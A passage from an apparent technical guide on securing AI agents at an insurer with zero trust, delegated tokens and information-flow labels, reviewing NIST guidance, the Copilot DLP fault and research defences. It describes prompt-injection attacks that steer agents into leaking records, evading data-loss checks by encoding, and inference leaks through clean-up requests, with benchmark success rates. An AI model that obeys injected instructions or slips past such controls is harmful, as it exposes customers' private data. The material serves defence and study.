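    and the token names this user, agent, task and service
    and data.customer = task.customer
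    and data.tier <= lowest of (user.clearance, agent.ceiling, task.limit)
    and user, agent and task each hold every compartment in data.compartments
    and task.records_read < 10
otherwise deny
```

As before, the policy allows the claim record and refuses the doctor's report, which the agent requests next. The access proxy logs the refusal:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| User | Claims handler 117 |
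| Agent and task | Customer service agent, task 5521 |
| Request | Read document 90417 |
| Decision | Deny |
| Reason | Tier 3 is above the limit of 2; the agent and task lack "medical" |

The agent shouldn't see that reason. It should receive the same "not available" reply as for a document that doesn't exist, because knowing that a cancer clinic sent a report reveals part of what the report contains.

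The policy's last line also denies the agent access to unlabelled files. The rule "deny if the tier is above 2" looks equivalent but would allow access to them.

### Stale decisions and reliable logs

The policy decision point has to repeat this check for every request. Otherwise, an attacker can exploit a stale "allow" decision, as with the support agent that relied on approvals granted at start-up. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend fresh cryptographic proof of identity before every privileged call.

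Reusing access decisions for a few minutes would save the insurer time but delay revocation. If it reuses them for five minutes and a hijacked agent can read two records a second, the agent could read 600 more records after someone withdraws its access. Tying each token to one customer limits the damage more reliably than fast revocation, because the agent can read only that customer's records, however long the delay.

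Staff also need separate emergency controls for ending an agent's task and revoking its credentials. OpenAI points out that ending a task may leave a valid token with another service, and that revoking a credential doesn't stop work already under way. The insurer should practise using both controls, then check that the claims service refuses the old token.

OpenAI recommends that the log record at least the person who started the work, the agent and task, the relevant context and policy, the action and its destination, any approvals and decisions, and the result. Sensitive content should be left out or masked. The agent must not be able to edit the log. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, recommends relying on the log of the system that receives a request and treating an agent's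 account of its own actions as an unverified claim. The article criticises October 2026 US government guidance on AI incidents for listing the model, its surrounding software, the host computer and the network as layers to monitor, but not identities and tokens. Mitiga has a commercial interest in incident response, but the omission matters for the insurer because identity and token records may be the only ones it controls when an agent runs on a supplier's computers.

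### Giving an agent its own identity

The certificate in the third step identifies a workload, or running piece of software. SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is one standard way to issue it. The NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) lists SPIFFE among the standards that could identify agents.

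SPIRE, a program that implements SPIFFE, first compares facts about the workload, such as the computer it runs on and the software image it started from, with entries that administrators have registered. If they match, SPIRE issues a short-lived certificate with a name such as "agents/customer-service" and renews it while the workload runs, so nobody has to store a password for the agent.

This check, called attestation, shows which software is running but not what its model will do next. An agent that has just read an email containing a prompt injection keeps the same valid certificate. Code the agent writes may also count as part of the workload, which would let it request the certificate. Because the medical agent runs scripts, a small program outside the sandbox should hold the certificate and make the connections.

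An access decision needs more than the workload's name to identify an agent. OpenAI would combine the name with the task, the session and a bill of materials listing the agent's software components. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends a registry that ties each agent to its authorised roles, with staff regularly comparing the registry against the agents actually running. The policy decision point should refuse any agent or key that isn't in the registry.

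### Exchanging one token for another

RFC 8693, an internet standard from 2020, defines the exchange in the fourth step. The sandbox's proxy sends a token service two tokens. The subject token represents the person whose authority the agent will use, and the actor token represents the agent. The proxy also names the service it wants to reach and the permission it needs. If the insurer's rules allow the combination, the token service returns a new token with roughly these contents:

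```
subject:   claims handler 117
actor:     agents/customer-service
audience:  claims service
scope:     read claim record
task:      5521
expires:   in 5 minutes
```

The insurer adds the task number, and the other fields are standard. RFC 8693 calls this arrangement delegation and distinguishes it from impersonation, in which the new token names only the user. Impersonation would break the minimum rule because the policy decision point would check only the claims handler's clearance of 3, not the agent's ceiling of 2, and so could release the doctor's report.

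Restricted data can leak when one agent delegates work to another. The standard lets a token list earlier actors, but the receiving service may consider only the current one when it decides on access. If the customer service agent passes a question to the medical agent, whose ceiling is 3, the service applies only the medical agent's ceiling. The medical agent could then return restricted data that the customer service agent is not allowed to read.

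The token service can prevent this by writing the lowest limit so far into each new token. For a chain of agents $a_1$ to $a_n$, working for user $u$ on task $k$, the limit is

$$\min\big(\text{clearance}(u),\ \text{limit}(k),\ \text{ceiling}(a_1),\ \dots,\ \text{ceiling}(a_n)\big).$$

With this rule, the medical agent can use only confidential data when it works for the customer service agent. Agentic Mesh's *Anthropic's Zero Trust Agents* recommends a similar "derived grant", which keeps the original purpose and expiry time but narrows the authority for each subtask.

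An ordinary OAuth token is a bearer token, which works for anyone who holds it. The thieves in the Salesloft Drift case needed only such tokens. Under Anthropic's zero-trust framework, the test of a control is whether it makes an attack impossible or merely tedious. Hardt (2026) argues in *Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Sets the Right Test*, published on the blog of the identity company Hellō, that bearer tokens fail that test.

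A standard called DPoP solves part of this problem by requiring the sender to prove with each request that it holds a private key matching the token, so a stolen token is useless without the key. DPoP doesn't help when an attacker steers the agent itself, because the legitimate keyholder then sends the request.

### Acting for a user or as a service account

As a shortcut, developers often let an agent use a person's own login. NIST warned against this in a blog post on 27 August 2026. @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, a Japanese account of the post, reports that shared credentials make it hard to establish who took an action. In banking or healthcare, that can become a legal problem as well as a security one. NIST had the same concern about agents that run on a laptop with all of their user's permissions.

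Delegation suits any task that a person starts. A service account, which belongs to the software rather than to a person, suits tasks that run without a user, such as the nightly job that rebuilds the insurer's index of helpdesk solutions. The account needs its own clearance, an owner, and a short list of the data stores it may access.

A service account is dangerous when many people share it through an agent. If the customer service agent used one account that could open all 1,000,000 customer records, the policy decision point would receive the same identity for every customer. It could not distinguish a customer's request for her own record from a request for her neighbour's. The agent's software would have to keep the customers' records separate, and that check failed in Asana's connector. When a customer starts the conversation, the subject token should therefore come from her own login.

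NIST doesn't expect human approval to make up for excessive permissions. According to @IT, NIST compares frequent approval requests to the login prompts that people accept by reflex when attackers send enough of them. One alternative it describes is a "flight plan", a set of actions that someone approves in advance, with a control that stops the agent if it departs from them. The insurer's task record serves much the same purpose, and the handler approves it by starting ordinary work, so she sees no extra prompt.

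### NIST's work on agent identity

Section 5.7 of NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture*, written well before the current agents, covers non-person entities, meaning software that manages the zero-trust system in place of a human administrator. It leaves open how such software should authenticate. *Cómo desplegar Zero Trust para Agentes IA en Cloudflare (2)*, a Spanish guide from El lado del mal, applies that section's three warnings to AI agents generally. An agent may face a lower authentication standard than a person, such as a single key instead of multifactor authentication. An attacker may induce it to do something the attacker has no permission to do, or may steal its credentials and impersonate it.

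Workload certificates address the first warning, and key-bound tokens address the third. Neither prevents the second, which includes prompt injection. The minimum rule limits what an attacker can gain that way, but they can still misuse whatever it permits.

In a 2026 concept paper, Booth and colleagues propose a project to demonstrate existing identity standards on agents. Besides SPIFFE and OAuth, they consider SCIM, which creates and removes accounts across systems, and Next Generation Access Control, which stores users, data, attributes and policies as one graph and can update policy when an event occurs. The insurer could use SCIM to remove a retired agent's accounts, which might otherwise stay active in some applications. The project would focus on agents inside an organisation and exclude untrusted agents from elsewhere. It would also exclude systems that only retrieve documents and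 answer from them, which is most of what the insurer's staff agent does.

NIST received more than 600 responses and published ten design principles on 27 October 2026. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them. Each agent should have an accountable identity that staff can trace to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and the system should keep the agent's permissions separate from its decisions about what to try. NIST considers guardrails alone insufficient. It would combine delegation, least privilege, separate policy and deterministic access decisions to prevent confused deputy problems.

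NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten principles. It plans demonstrations and a practice guide, but the project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists the work as open for comments. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that a September 2026 executive order requires US agencies to use for AI.) An organisation building now can use the established parts, SPIFFE and OAuth, with reasonable confidence, but should expect to replace some of the newer connections between them.

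One of those newer standards is AuthZEN, which @IT lists among the tools that NIST mentions. It gives enforcement points a common way to query an external policy decision point. The insurer could use it to apply one policy at access proxies from different suppliers, instead of copying the tier rules into each product and having to keep the copies consistent.

### Fitting the scheme to what the insurer owns

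The insurer's existing products can do most of the work, but each needs additions for agents and each leaves something out:

| Existing system | Its job | Addition for agents | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity provider | Signs users in and issues tokens | Agent identities and token exchange | How an agent uses a valid token |
| Access proxy | Enforces decisions in front of data services | Agent, task and tier in each decision | Requests that take another route |
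| Microsegmentation | Blocks traffic between zones | A zone for each agent and each tier's stores | Leaks over permitted connections |
| Data-loss prevention | Searches outgoing content for sensitive data | Checks on tool calls and prompts to outside models | Sensitive facts in new words |
| Labels | Supply the tier | A catalogue that the policy decision point can query | New text that has no label |

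The access proxy works only if agents can't go around it. An old database password in a script would let an agent reach the customer records without any check on their tier, so the claims service should refuse every caller except the access proxy. Pomerium's *Understanding Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Guide* (2026) says Anthropic's framework also puts identity checks at the receiving service first, with network segmentation as a backstop, because an attacker who reaches a network boundary can continue through it if the services beyond accept any caller.

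Segmentation is still worth having. In the Australian Signals Directorate's example, the attacker moves from the support agent to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. Putting each agent in a separate zone would make this harder. The insurer can start with the three agents and the data stores they use, without dividing its whole network first.

Data-loss prevention (DLP) software checks for patterns such as patient numbers, or for labels on files. It could catch an agent attaching a medical file to an email, but could easily miss a typed sentence mentioning that the customer has begun chemotherapy, because there is no number or file label to detect. An attacker could also evade these checks by injecting an instruction to translate or encode the data. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends DLP controls tuned to agents' behaviour. These are useful as a last check, but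 the fixed recipients and short egress lists should be the main defence.

### Maturity frameworks

The Zero Trust Maturity Model from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ranks how far an organisation has taken zero trust. It has five pillars, one of which is data, and four stages: Traditional, Initial, Advanced and Optimal. In the data pillar, an organisation at the Traditional stage uses static permissions. At the Advanced stage, automated access controls consider the data's category, the user's identity and the risk from the device, and can limit how long access lasts. The insurer's policy fits this stage. At the Optimal stage, the organisation grants only the access needed, only when it is needed, and continuously reviews permissions.

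The data pillar also covers finding and labelling data, and an organisation can be at a different stage in each activity. If data is labelled haphazardly, even a precise access policy will enforce the wrong tiers. The US National Security Agency's Zero Trust Implementation Guidelines put discovery first for a similar reason. In January 2026 the agency published a primer and the Discovery Phase, which is about learning what data, applications, assets and services an organisation has and who uses them.

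Resilient Cyber, a newsletter by a practitioner with years of experience on federal security programmes, estimates that most organisations are still between CISA's first two stages, held back by old systems, flat networks and internal politics. This is one practitioner's estimate, not a survey, but it is a good reason not to assume that existing systems are ready. The insurer needs to reach an advanced stage only on the paths its agents use, which is much less work than upgrading the whole company.

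Microsoft has added an AI pillar to its Zero Trust Workshop, a planning exercise that now includes 700 controls in 116 groups. The pillar covers how an organisation secures agents' identities and access, protects data that AI uses or generates, and monitors and governs AI use. Microsoft has also extended its automated assessment of security settings to data and networks, and has promised an AI version for summer 2026.

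Anthropic's May 2026 framework is specifically for agents and has three maturity tiers. They are named Foundation, Advanced and Optimized in the announcement, Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026), but Foundation, Enterprise and Advanced in the guide. Pomerium quotes the guide as saying "Expect the Advanced tier to become Enterprise standard as the space evolves", and Resilient Cyber also uses the guide's names. Because "Advanced" is the middle tier in the announcement and the top tier in the guide, a contract that requires "Advanced" controls should list them.

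According to Pomerium, which sells access software, the guide's Foundation tier requires cryptographic identities, short-lived tokens and denial by default. The Enterprise tier adds access rules based on attributes such as time and data sensitivity. Only the Advanced tier checks permission at every action instead of once per session, and Pomerium describes that tier as aspirational for most organisations. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend checking each request, without treating this as aspirational. The insurer should follow the agencies for confidential and restricted data. If permission is checked only once per session, an attacker who injects an instruction midway can use permissions the agent was granted before it read that instruction.

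The guide also distinguishes least privilege, which limits what an agent can access, from least agency, which also limits what it can do, how often and where. Resilient Cyber gives the example of having an agent fill in a few blanks in a fixed query instead of letting it write any database command. The insurer's policy applies least agency by stopping a task after ten records.

### The Copilot label fault

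Enforcement can fail even when the labels are correct, as happened with Microsoft 365 Copilot in early 2026. Organisations can set a DLP rule that keeps Copilot from processing emails and documents with a chosen label. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) reports that the rule failed for emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders, so Copilot Chat could summarise messages there that were labelled "confidential". In service advisory CW1226324, Microsoft attributed the fault to a "code issue".

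Customers first reported the problem on 21 January. The advisory is dated 3 February, and Microsoft was rolling out a fix by 10 February. Intelligibberish's *Microsoft Copilot Was Reading 'Confidential' Emails for a Month* (2026) says Microsoft confirmed the bug on 18 February and had deployed the fix worldwide. The month in that headline starts with the first report, but Office365ITPros could not tell whether the fault began earlier. Underhill's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls* (2026) also reports Microsoft's confirmation. The fault is therefore well established, but the number of affected messages is not.

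TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* adds that sent messages presumably exposed the earlier emails quoted in them. If so, the bug could have exposed inbox emails even though it was limited to two folders, because a reply in Sent Items can quote a long exchange from the inbox.

According to Intelligibberish, Microsoft responded that nobody saw information they weren't already authorised to see. In terms of the minimum rule, Copilot respected the user's clearance but exceeded the lower ceiling that the organisation had set for the agent with the label. This matters even if the email's author was the only reader, because confidential text in a summary can end up in a document with a wider audience, and an attacker using something like EchoLeak would have had more to steal from the model's context.

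None of these accounts describes an attacker or an email leaving a customer's organisation. Copilot had general access to the mailbox, and the rule excluded labelled items. When the software failed to apply the exclusion, Copilot kept its access to those items. A policy that denies everything except listed items would more likely have failed by hiding harmless emails, and users would have complained quickly.

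A second barrier would also have helped. Office365ITPros recommends Restricted Content Discovery, which hides whole SharePoint sites from Copilot without relying on a label on each document. It wouldn't have covered these mailboxes, but it works on the same principle as the insurer's separate stores for each tier.

The insurer should also test the rule everywhere the data can be stored. Office365ITPros remarks that checking Sent Items seems an easy test. Staff could place a labelled email about a made-up project in each kind of folder, ask the agent about it every day, and raise an alarm if it reveals any detail. When Office365ITPros ran a similar test after the fix, Copilot said it had found a relevant email but could not disclose the contents. The rule worked, but the reply still revealed that the email existed.

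### Whether agents break zero trust

The Copilot fault was an error in carrying out a policy, but critics argue that zero trust would leave a gap even if every component worked. The Identity Defined Security Alliance's *Enforcing Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Framework* argues that identity controls grant access and audit it afterwards but don't govern an agent's behaviour in between. Anthropic likewise accepts that traditional access controls won't stop agents from misusing legitimate permissions.

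Resilient Cyber attributes the difficulty to zero trust's assumption that a user or program will behave predictably within set limits, whereas an agent may respond differently to identical inputs. In its example, an agent that is allowed to read a customer database and send email sends out the records because of an injected prompt or an unexpected chain of reasoning, even though the access controls worked correctly.

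Zero trust already allows for unpredictable people and assumes that an attacker may control an account. However, agents weaken one of its safeguards, monitoring for unusual behaviour. A payroll clerk who suddenly opens hundreds of medical files stands out, but an agent with varied tasks may have no stable pattern to depart from. It can also finish the damage before anyone looks.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want organisations to manage agents within established security frameworks, including zero trust, rather than as a separate discipline. They reason that AI systems are IT systems that run on ordinary computers and networks and are open to many of the same attacks. The same guidance would limit agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The agencies think existing frameworks are the right place to start, but they don't claim that the frameworks make an agent safe with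 medical files. Resilient Cyber accepts the principles of zero trust and objects mainly to how hard they are to carry out, so its position is closer to the agencies' than their headlines suggest.

They might still disagree on whether agents need a new kind of control. Agentic Mesh argues that they do, because an agent can have a verified identity and a good sandbox and still lack authority for a particular action. It proposes a short-lived "execution grant" for each operation that would state the user, agent, task, permitted action, limits on its parameters and expiry time. The insurer's token and task record already contain most of that, and a zero-trust policy decision point can check the rest if someone supplies the attributes. This part of the gap needs more detailed policies, which existing systems can enforce.

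Even with more detail, the policy decision point can't determine why an agent made a request or what the agent has done with earlier answers. Suppose a claim record includes an investigator's note that the insurer suspects fraud. The customer service agent is allowed to read the record and to write to the customer, so the policy decision point allows both requests. The second request doesn't show that the draft repeats the note. This can happen without an attacker, since the agent might include the note to explain a delay.

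Booth and colleagues request public comment on how to determine the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined, and whether the user may see the result, but they don't offer an answer. To catch the fraud note, the insurer's software would have to record what the agent has read and label whatever the agent writes next accordingly.

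## Moving information between tiers

A customer emails to ask why the insurer hasn't paid her claim. The answer is in a confidential record and her inbox is outside the company, so any useful reply moves information out of the confidential tier. Her registered address is an approved destination for her record, but the record also contains the investigator's note about suspected fraud, which she must not see. The policy decision point can't detect whether a reply repeats that note.

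Information-flow control connects the two checks. Software outside the model keeps a context label, which records the sensitivity and trust level of everything the agent has read in a session. The software compares each outgoing message with that label.

### How a label follows the data

A secrecy label can be a list of the people who may read an item. The insurer can derive this list from the tier and compartments in its catalogue. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) combines two lists by keeping only the people on both. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read text derived from both. The combined list is the join, or least upper bound, of the two labels in Denning's lattice, because a label with fewer readers is higher.

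Let $R$ be the set of permitted readers and $T$ the trust level, with 1 for trusted and 0 for untrusted. When the agent reads an item $d$, the software updates the context label:

$$R_{\text{context}} \leftarrow R_{\text{context}} \cap R(d), \qquad T_{\text{context}} \leftarrow \min\big(T_{\text{context}},\, T(d)\big)$$

The agent may send a message to a set of recipients $Q$ only if $Q \subseteq R_{\text{context}}$, so that every recipient may read everything in the context. In the customer's case, the label changes like this:

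| Step | What the agent does | Who may read the item | Who may read the context afterwards | Context trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Receives the task of explaining the delay | Everyone | Everyone | Trusted |
| 2 | Reads the customer's email | The customer and claims staff | The customer and claims staff | Untrusted |
| 3 | Reads the payment page of her record | The customer and claims staff | The customer and claims staff | Untrusted |
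| 4 | Reads the investigator's note | Claims staff | Claims staff | Untrusted |
| 5 | Tries to email the customer | | Blocked, because she is no longer a permitted reader | |

The software would have allowed the reply after step 3, but after step 4 it blocks every reply to the customer, even a bare apology. The trace also depends on the note having its own label. If the insurer gave the whole record one label, the software would either block all replies or let the note out.

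Kolluri and colleagues allow an agent to send data if every recipient may read it or if the agent decided to send it in a trusted context. The second condition lets a user tell an agent to share a private file but prevents an injected instruction from doing the same. That condition is too loose for sensitivity tiers. If a claims handler asked for the draft and the agent had read no outside text, the agent could send the customer the fraud note by mistake. The insurer should require the first condition for every message and handle exceptions as explicit releases.

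The software also has to account for the data a tool call will read. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it to someone outside the company in a single call. Before the call, the context contains nothing secret, so a check of the current label would allow the email. The APPA system instead calculates the label that the call would produce and checks the recipient against that. It checks again when the result arrives, because a tool may return something more sensitive than its description suggests.

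Kravchenko and colleagues prove that an agent can never unblock a message by reading more, because a new item can never add to the list of permitted readers. The insurer therefore has to either keep the sensitive text out of the agent's context or authorise its release, which is called declassification.

### Why labels creep upwards

Nobody can yet reliably tell which inputs shaped a model's output, which *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes as a research challenge. An agent's reply therefore has to carry the labels of everything the agent has read.

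Labels can become stricter than the content requires, a problem called label creep. Suppose one agent answers two customers in the same session. Only the first customer and claims staff may read the first email, and only the second customer and claims staff may read the second. Once the agent has read both, only claims staff may read what it writes, so it can't reply to either customer.

Some researchers try to estimate which inputs influenced an output and apply only those inputs' labels. Kravchenko and colleagues think a sound method of this kind could give APPA more precise labels. But a method that missed an influence would release data, so the insurer shouldn't rely on this approach for confidential or restricted files.

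The simplest remedy is to start over with an empty context. SEAgent, the mandatory access control framework from January 2026, clears both the agent's context and its record of information flows after each user request. According to Ji and colleagues, keeping the flow record could make the software wrongly link an old web search to a later request for a photo. If the software kept only the context, a web page could plant an instruction for the agent to follow at the next request, and the software would have no record of where the instruction came from. When a later request needs earlier information, a separate model selects it, and the software restores its flow history along with the text.

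For the insurer, using one session per customer question has much the same effect, but it doesn't solve the original problem because the payment page and the fraud note belong to the same question.

### Labels on tools instead of documents

SEAgent attaches fixed labels to tools, agents and databases, so nobody has to label every document. A tool's labels describe what it acts on, what it does, how much harm it could cause, whether its results are private, and whether they are trustworthy. Administrators then write rules about paths between tools, agents and databases. One rule blocks any path to the email tool from a tool that returns highly sensitive personal data.

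Ji and colleagues tested SEAgent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks with prompt injections planted in the data. The attacks succeeded 39.1% of the time against an unprotected agent, 0.8% against IsolateGPT and never against SEAgent. In a second test, they planted instructions in a document database that the agent searched. SEAgent again blocked every attack, but 43–55% succeeded against IsolateGPT's central planner, because IsolateGPT's isolation didn't cover what the planner read.

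These labels are too coarse for the insurer. The same tool would return the payment page and the fraud note, so both would get the same label, and the email rule would block legitimate replies as well as leaks. SEAgent also allows any action that matches no rule. That suits an organisation adding protection to existing agents, but the insurer's policy has to deny whatever it doesn't list.

### Hiding text from the planner

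If the planner, the model that chooses the next action, never reads a sensitive or untrusted item, that item can't influence its choice. Two systems from 2025, FIDES and CaMeL, do this with the "dual LLM" pattern that Willison proposed in 2023. The software stores a tool's result in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool or to a quarantined model, which reads the text but can't call tools.

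For the late claim, the planner could receive two names, "payment page" and "investigator's note". It would have the quarantined model write a reply from the payment page alone. That reply would have only the payment page's label, so the software could send it to the customer. Text hidden in her email could at worst distort the reply's wording, because the quarantined model never receives the note.

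CaMeL and FIDES differ in what the planner can do when it needs more than a variable's name. CaMeL's planner writes a program from the user's request, and its plan can't depend on results that arrive later. Each value carries a record of its source and permitted readers, which the software checks before a tool uses the value. FIDES lets the planner read a variable's contents, but the context then takes on that variable's label and the agent loses the corresponding permissions.

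Kolluri and colleagues report that defences of this kind lowered task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30% in the 2025 studies. They consider the comparison unfair because it compared a protected agent working alone with an unprotected agent that could take any action without asking. Products such as GitHub Copilot ask a person to approve consequential actions. Kolluri and colleagues therefore measured how many tasks an agent finishes without approval and how many approvals it needs overall.

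They also built Prudentia, an extension of FIDES that shows the planner the labels and rules it has to work within. Before opening a variable, the planner must explain why it needs the contents and list the tool calls it intends to make next. With OpenAI's o3-mini model on AgentDojo, the results were:

| Agent | Tasks completed with no approval | Approvals needed in completed tasks |
|---|---:|---:|
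| No flow control, with approval for every consequential action | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Flow control without hidden variables | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | About 17 |

With the newer o4-mini and unlimited approvals, Prudentia completed 73.2% of tasks, compared with 75.7% for FIDES, but needed 19.2 approvals instead of 36.8. Six of the eight people who wrote the paper also worked on FIDES. They took the attack success rate on AgentDojo to be zero by design because they assumed a person would stop any harmful action sent for approval.

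On WASP, a benchmark with simulated GitLab and Reddit sites, attackers diverted the unprotected agents in 15–61% of cases, depending on the site and model, and never diverted Prudentia. Prudentia also completed at least as many tasks in every comparison, because injected text no longer confused the planner. WASP suits this design unusually well because the agent only has to post a comment or upvote a post, so it never needs to read the text that the software hides. An agent that has to read a customer's letter to decide what to do would benefit less.

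### Reading in a disposable branch

Some tasks require an agent to read the sensitive text and act on it. APPA lets it do the reading in a temporary branch. For the late claim, this would work as follows:

1. The main agent specifies the only answers it will accept, such as "waiting for documents", "waiting for the next payment run" or "still being assessed".
2. The software copies the conversation so far, with its label, into a new branch.
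3. The branch reads the claim record, including the investigator's note, and chooses an answer. Its own label tightens, but the main agent's label stays the same.
4. The software checks that the answer is on the list, deletes the branch's conversation and returns the answer to the main agent.

The branch has to start with the main agent's label. Otherwise an agent could read a secret, open a branch with a clean label and send the secret from there. Deleting the branch also doesn't undo actions taken from it, such as sending an email.

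Permitted answers include yes or no, numbers within a range and choices from a closed list, but not free text. This keeps an attacker's instructions out of the main context, though a hijacked branch can still return a false answer. Checking an answer's form also doesn't declassify it, so someone with authority over the record must decide whether the customer may receive it.

Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA with three recent models: GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash. One of their benchmarks, Bench-Corp, has 20 simulated office tasks that resemble the insurer's problem. In one task, the agent combines confidential briefs from human resources and finance and tries to send the result to two executives, only one of whom is allowed to read both. Agents without enforcement completed 90.0–92.5% of Bench-Corp tasks, and attacks on them succeeded 30.0–39.5% of the time. With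 APPA, the agents completed 88–90% and no attack succeeded in 600 runs.

Most of that performance came from the ways APPA lets an agent continue after a block. With Luna, removing the branches cut completion from 88% to 56.5%. Removing the remedies APPA suggests with each refusal cut it to 35%. Attacks still never succeeded, so the branches and remedies made the agent more useful without weakening its protection.

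Kravchenko and colleagues designed Bench-Corp to exercise APPA's features, which favours their own system. Two versions of FIDES completed 36–46% of the benchmark's tasks, and 26–35% of attacks against them succeeded. These results are weak evidence about FIDES in general, because the FIDES policies that the team used left out several rules that Bench-Corp tests, including exact recipients and the order of steps. On AgentThreatBench, which others wrote, APPA completed 64–77% of tasks and again blocked every attack. With DeepSeek, one FIDES version completed more AgentThreatBench tasks than APPA under ordinary prompts (72.5% against 64.2%), though one attack in 120 runs succeeded against it.

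### Planning before reading

An agent could also write its whole plan before it reads anything. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) presents a design of this kind for agents that keep information between requests. The planner runs once per request and writes a complete plan in a small language with six kinds of step. Software then calculates the label of every value in the plan and rejects the plan if any step would break a rule. It runs tools only if the plan passes, and their results never return to the planner.

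Checking the plan in advance reveals leaks that a check on each message's text would miss. Suppose the plan sends the customer one standard letter if the record contains a fraud note and another if it doesn't. Neither letter mentions fraud, but anyone who knows about both can tell from the one sent whether the record contains a fraud note. SPA gives every step in a conditional branch the label of its condition. Both letters therefore take on the note's label, and SPA rejects the plan.

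SPA stores results from earlier requests with their labels and shows later planners only a description of each result. In one of Girrens and Wang's examples, an agent saves an invoice containing an attacker's bank account number on Monday, and on Tuesday the user asks it to pay the invoice. The saved account number is still labeled untrusted, so the agent can't send a payment to it.

Girrens and Wang tested SPA with GPT-5.4 nano on AgentDojo's 97 tasks. Without flow control, the agent completed 53.0% of tasks, and 0.4% of attacks succeeded. Flow control reduced successful attacks to zero but lowered completion to 29.0%. On a version of the benchmark that spreads each task over several requests, flow control reduced completion from 62.5% to 35.3%. They don't report results for an ordinary agent that alternates between reading and planning, so it is unknown how much SPA as a whole reduces completion.

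The software rejected about 53% of single-request runs, usually because a plan passed untrusted data to a tool that required trusted input. Many legitimate tasks involve this, such as paying an invoice. Unlike APPA, SPA doesn't allow a second attempt. It doesn't tell the planner why a plan failed, because an attacker could use that feedback to adjust a harmful plan until it passed.

### What a small answer can reveal

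Restricting an agent to short answers limits how much it can leak, but short answers can still reveal sensitive information. A choice among $n$ options carries at most $\log_2 n$ bits of information, so a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit. Twenty such answers can distinguish $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ possibilities, enough to single out any one of the insurer's million customers. A single yes-or-no answer can also reveal an entire secret, such as whether a customer is under investigation for fraud.

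Data can leak even when an agent writes nothing. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim et al., 2026) describes a test in which an agent holds a man's mental health diagnosis. His ex-wife creates a shared page of true and false statements about him and asks the agent to delete the ones that don't match its records. The agent deletes the false statements, so she learns that the remaining ones are true. One defence instructed the agent to verify the requester's identity and get consent before sharing anything. The attack still revealed 75.6% of the sensitive items, because the agent didn't recognise the clean-up as a request for information.

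The insurer therefore has to consider what a recipient could infer from each permitted answer. In the claims example, "still being assessed" would reveal the investigation if the agent used it only for suspected fraud, so the head of claims should make sure the agent also gives that answer for ordinary delays. Customers could also learn to recognize an investigation from the delay itself if suspicious claims always wait for human approval and others get an instant reply.

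### Redaction and a second model

Redaction removes the sensitive part of a document so that the rest can move to a lower tier. It is most reliable when the software copies out a known field. One Bench-Corp task requires the name of an employee's onboarding buddy from a confidential personnel file, and software can extract only that name. The insurer can do the same with a payment date. Free text is harder to redact, because redaction software can miss a reworded secret just as data-loss prevention software can.

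Shim and colleagues use a second language model for this judgement. Their system, FlowSeal, has a three-level lattice, with outside destinations at the bottom, the agent's working memory in the middle and the protected records at the top. When the agent tries to write to an outside destination that the data's owner hasn't approved, software intercepts the call. The second model receives only the proposed text and the protected records that the agent has read. It must block any text that reveals, confirms, denies or paraphrases anything in those records.

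With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the agent, FlowSeal reduced leakage in the clean-up attack from 75.6% to 2.3%. It also reduced leakage from 52.2% to 0.5% in an attack where the requester asks the agent to fill in its section of a shared document. FlowSeal completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 44.7% for the identity-and-consent defence and 75.9% for the best of the other prompt-based defences.

The second model accounts for much of this usefulness. When Shim and colleagues replaced it with a rule that always blocked unknown recipients, the agent completed none of the harmless tasks. With a rule that always allowed the message, leakage in the shared document attack rose to 24.9%. FlowSeal is also overcautious. In a test where the data's owner would consent if asked, it delivered the information only 32.7% of the time, compared with 61–86% for the other defences, partly because its agent often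 failed to ask.

Shim and colleagues excluded prompt injection from their tests. An attacker who controls the agent's output could try to include instructions for the second model, which has to read it. They also claim, without having tested FIDES, that it relies on the model to enforce its policies, but Kolluri and colleagues describe software checks outside the model. The insurer could use a second model to stop some messages that its rules would allow, but it shouldn't let that model alone authorize the release of restricted data. Three levels are also too few to distinguish the insurer's four tiers.

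### Human approval and fatigue

A data owner can approve releases that no general rule covers. In APPA, an approval applies to one exact call, including its recipient and content, and leaves the context label unchanged. If the head of claims approves one letter to a customer, the agent needs another approval for the next letter. SEAgent instead offers the user an "always allow" option that permanently exempts that path, so one careless choice can leave a security gap.

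Prudentia can also ask a person to endorse data, which means marking untrusted text as trusted. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email listing ten jobs, which a person can endorse once instead of approving ten separate actions. However, a person who overlooks a hidden instruction in the email endorses that too. Prudentia has no equivalent for releasing private information, because that decision depends on the particular recipient and purpose.

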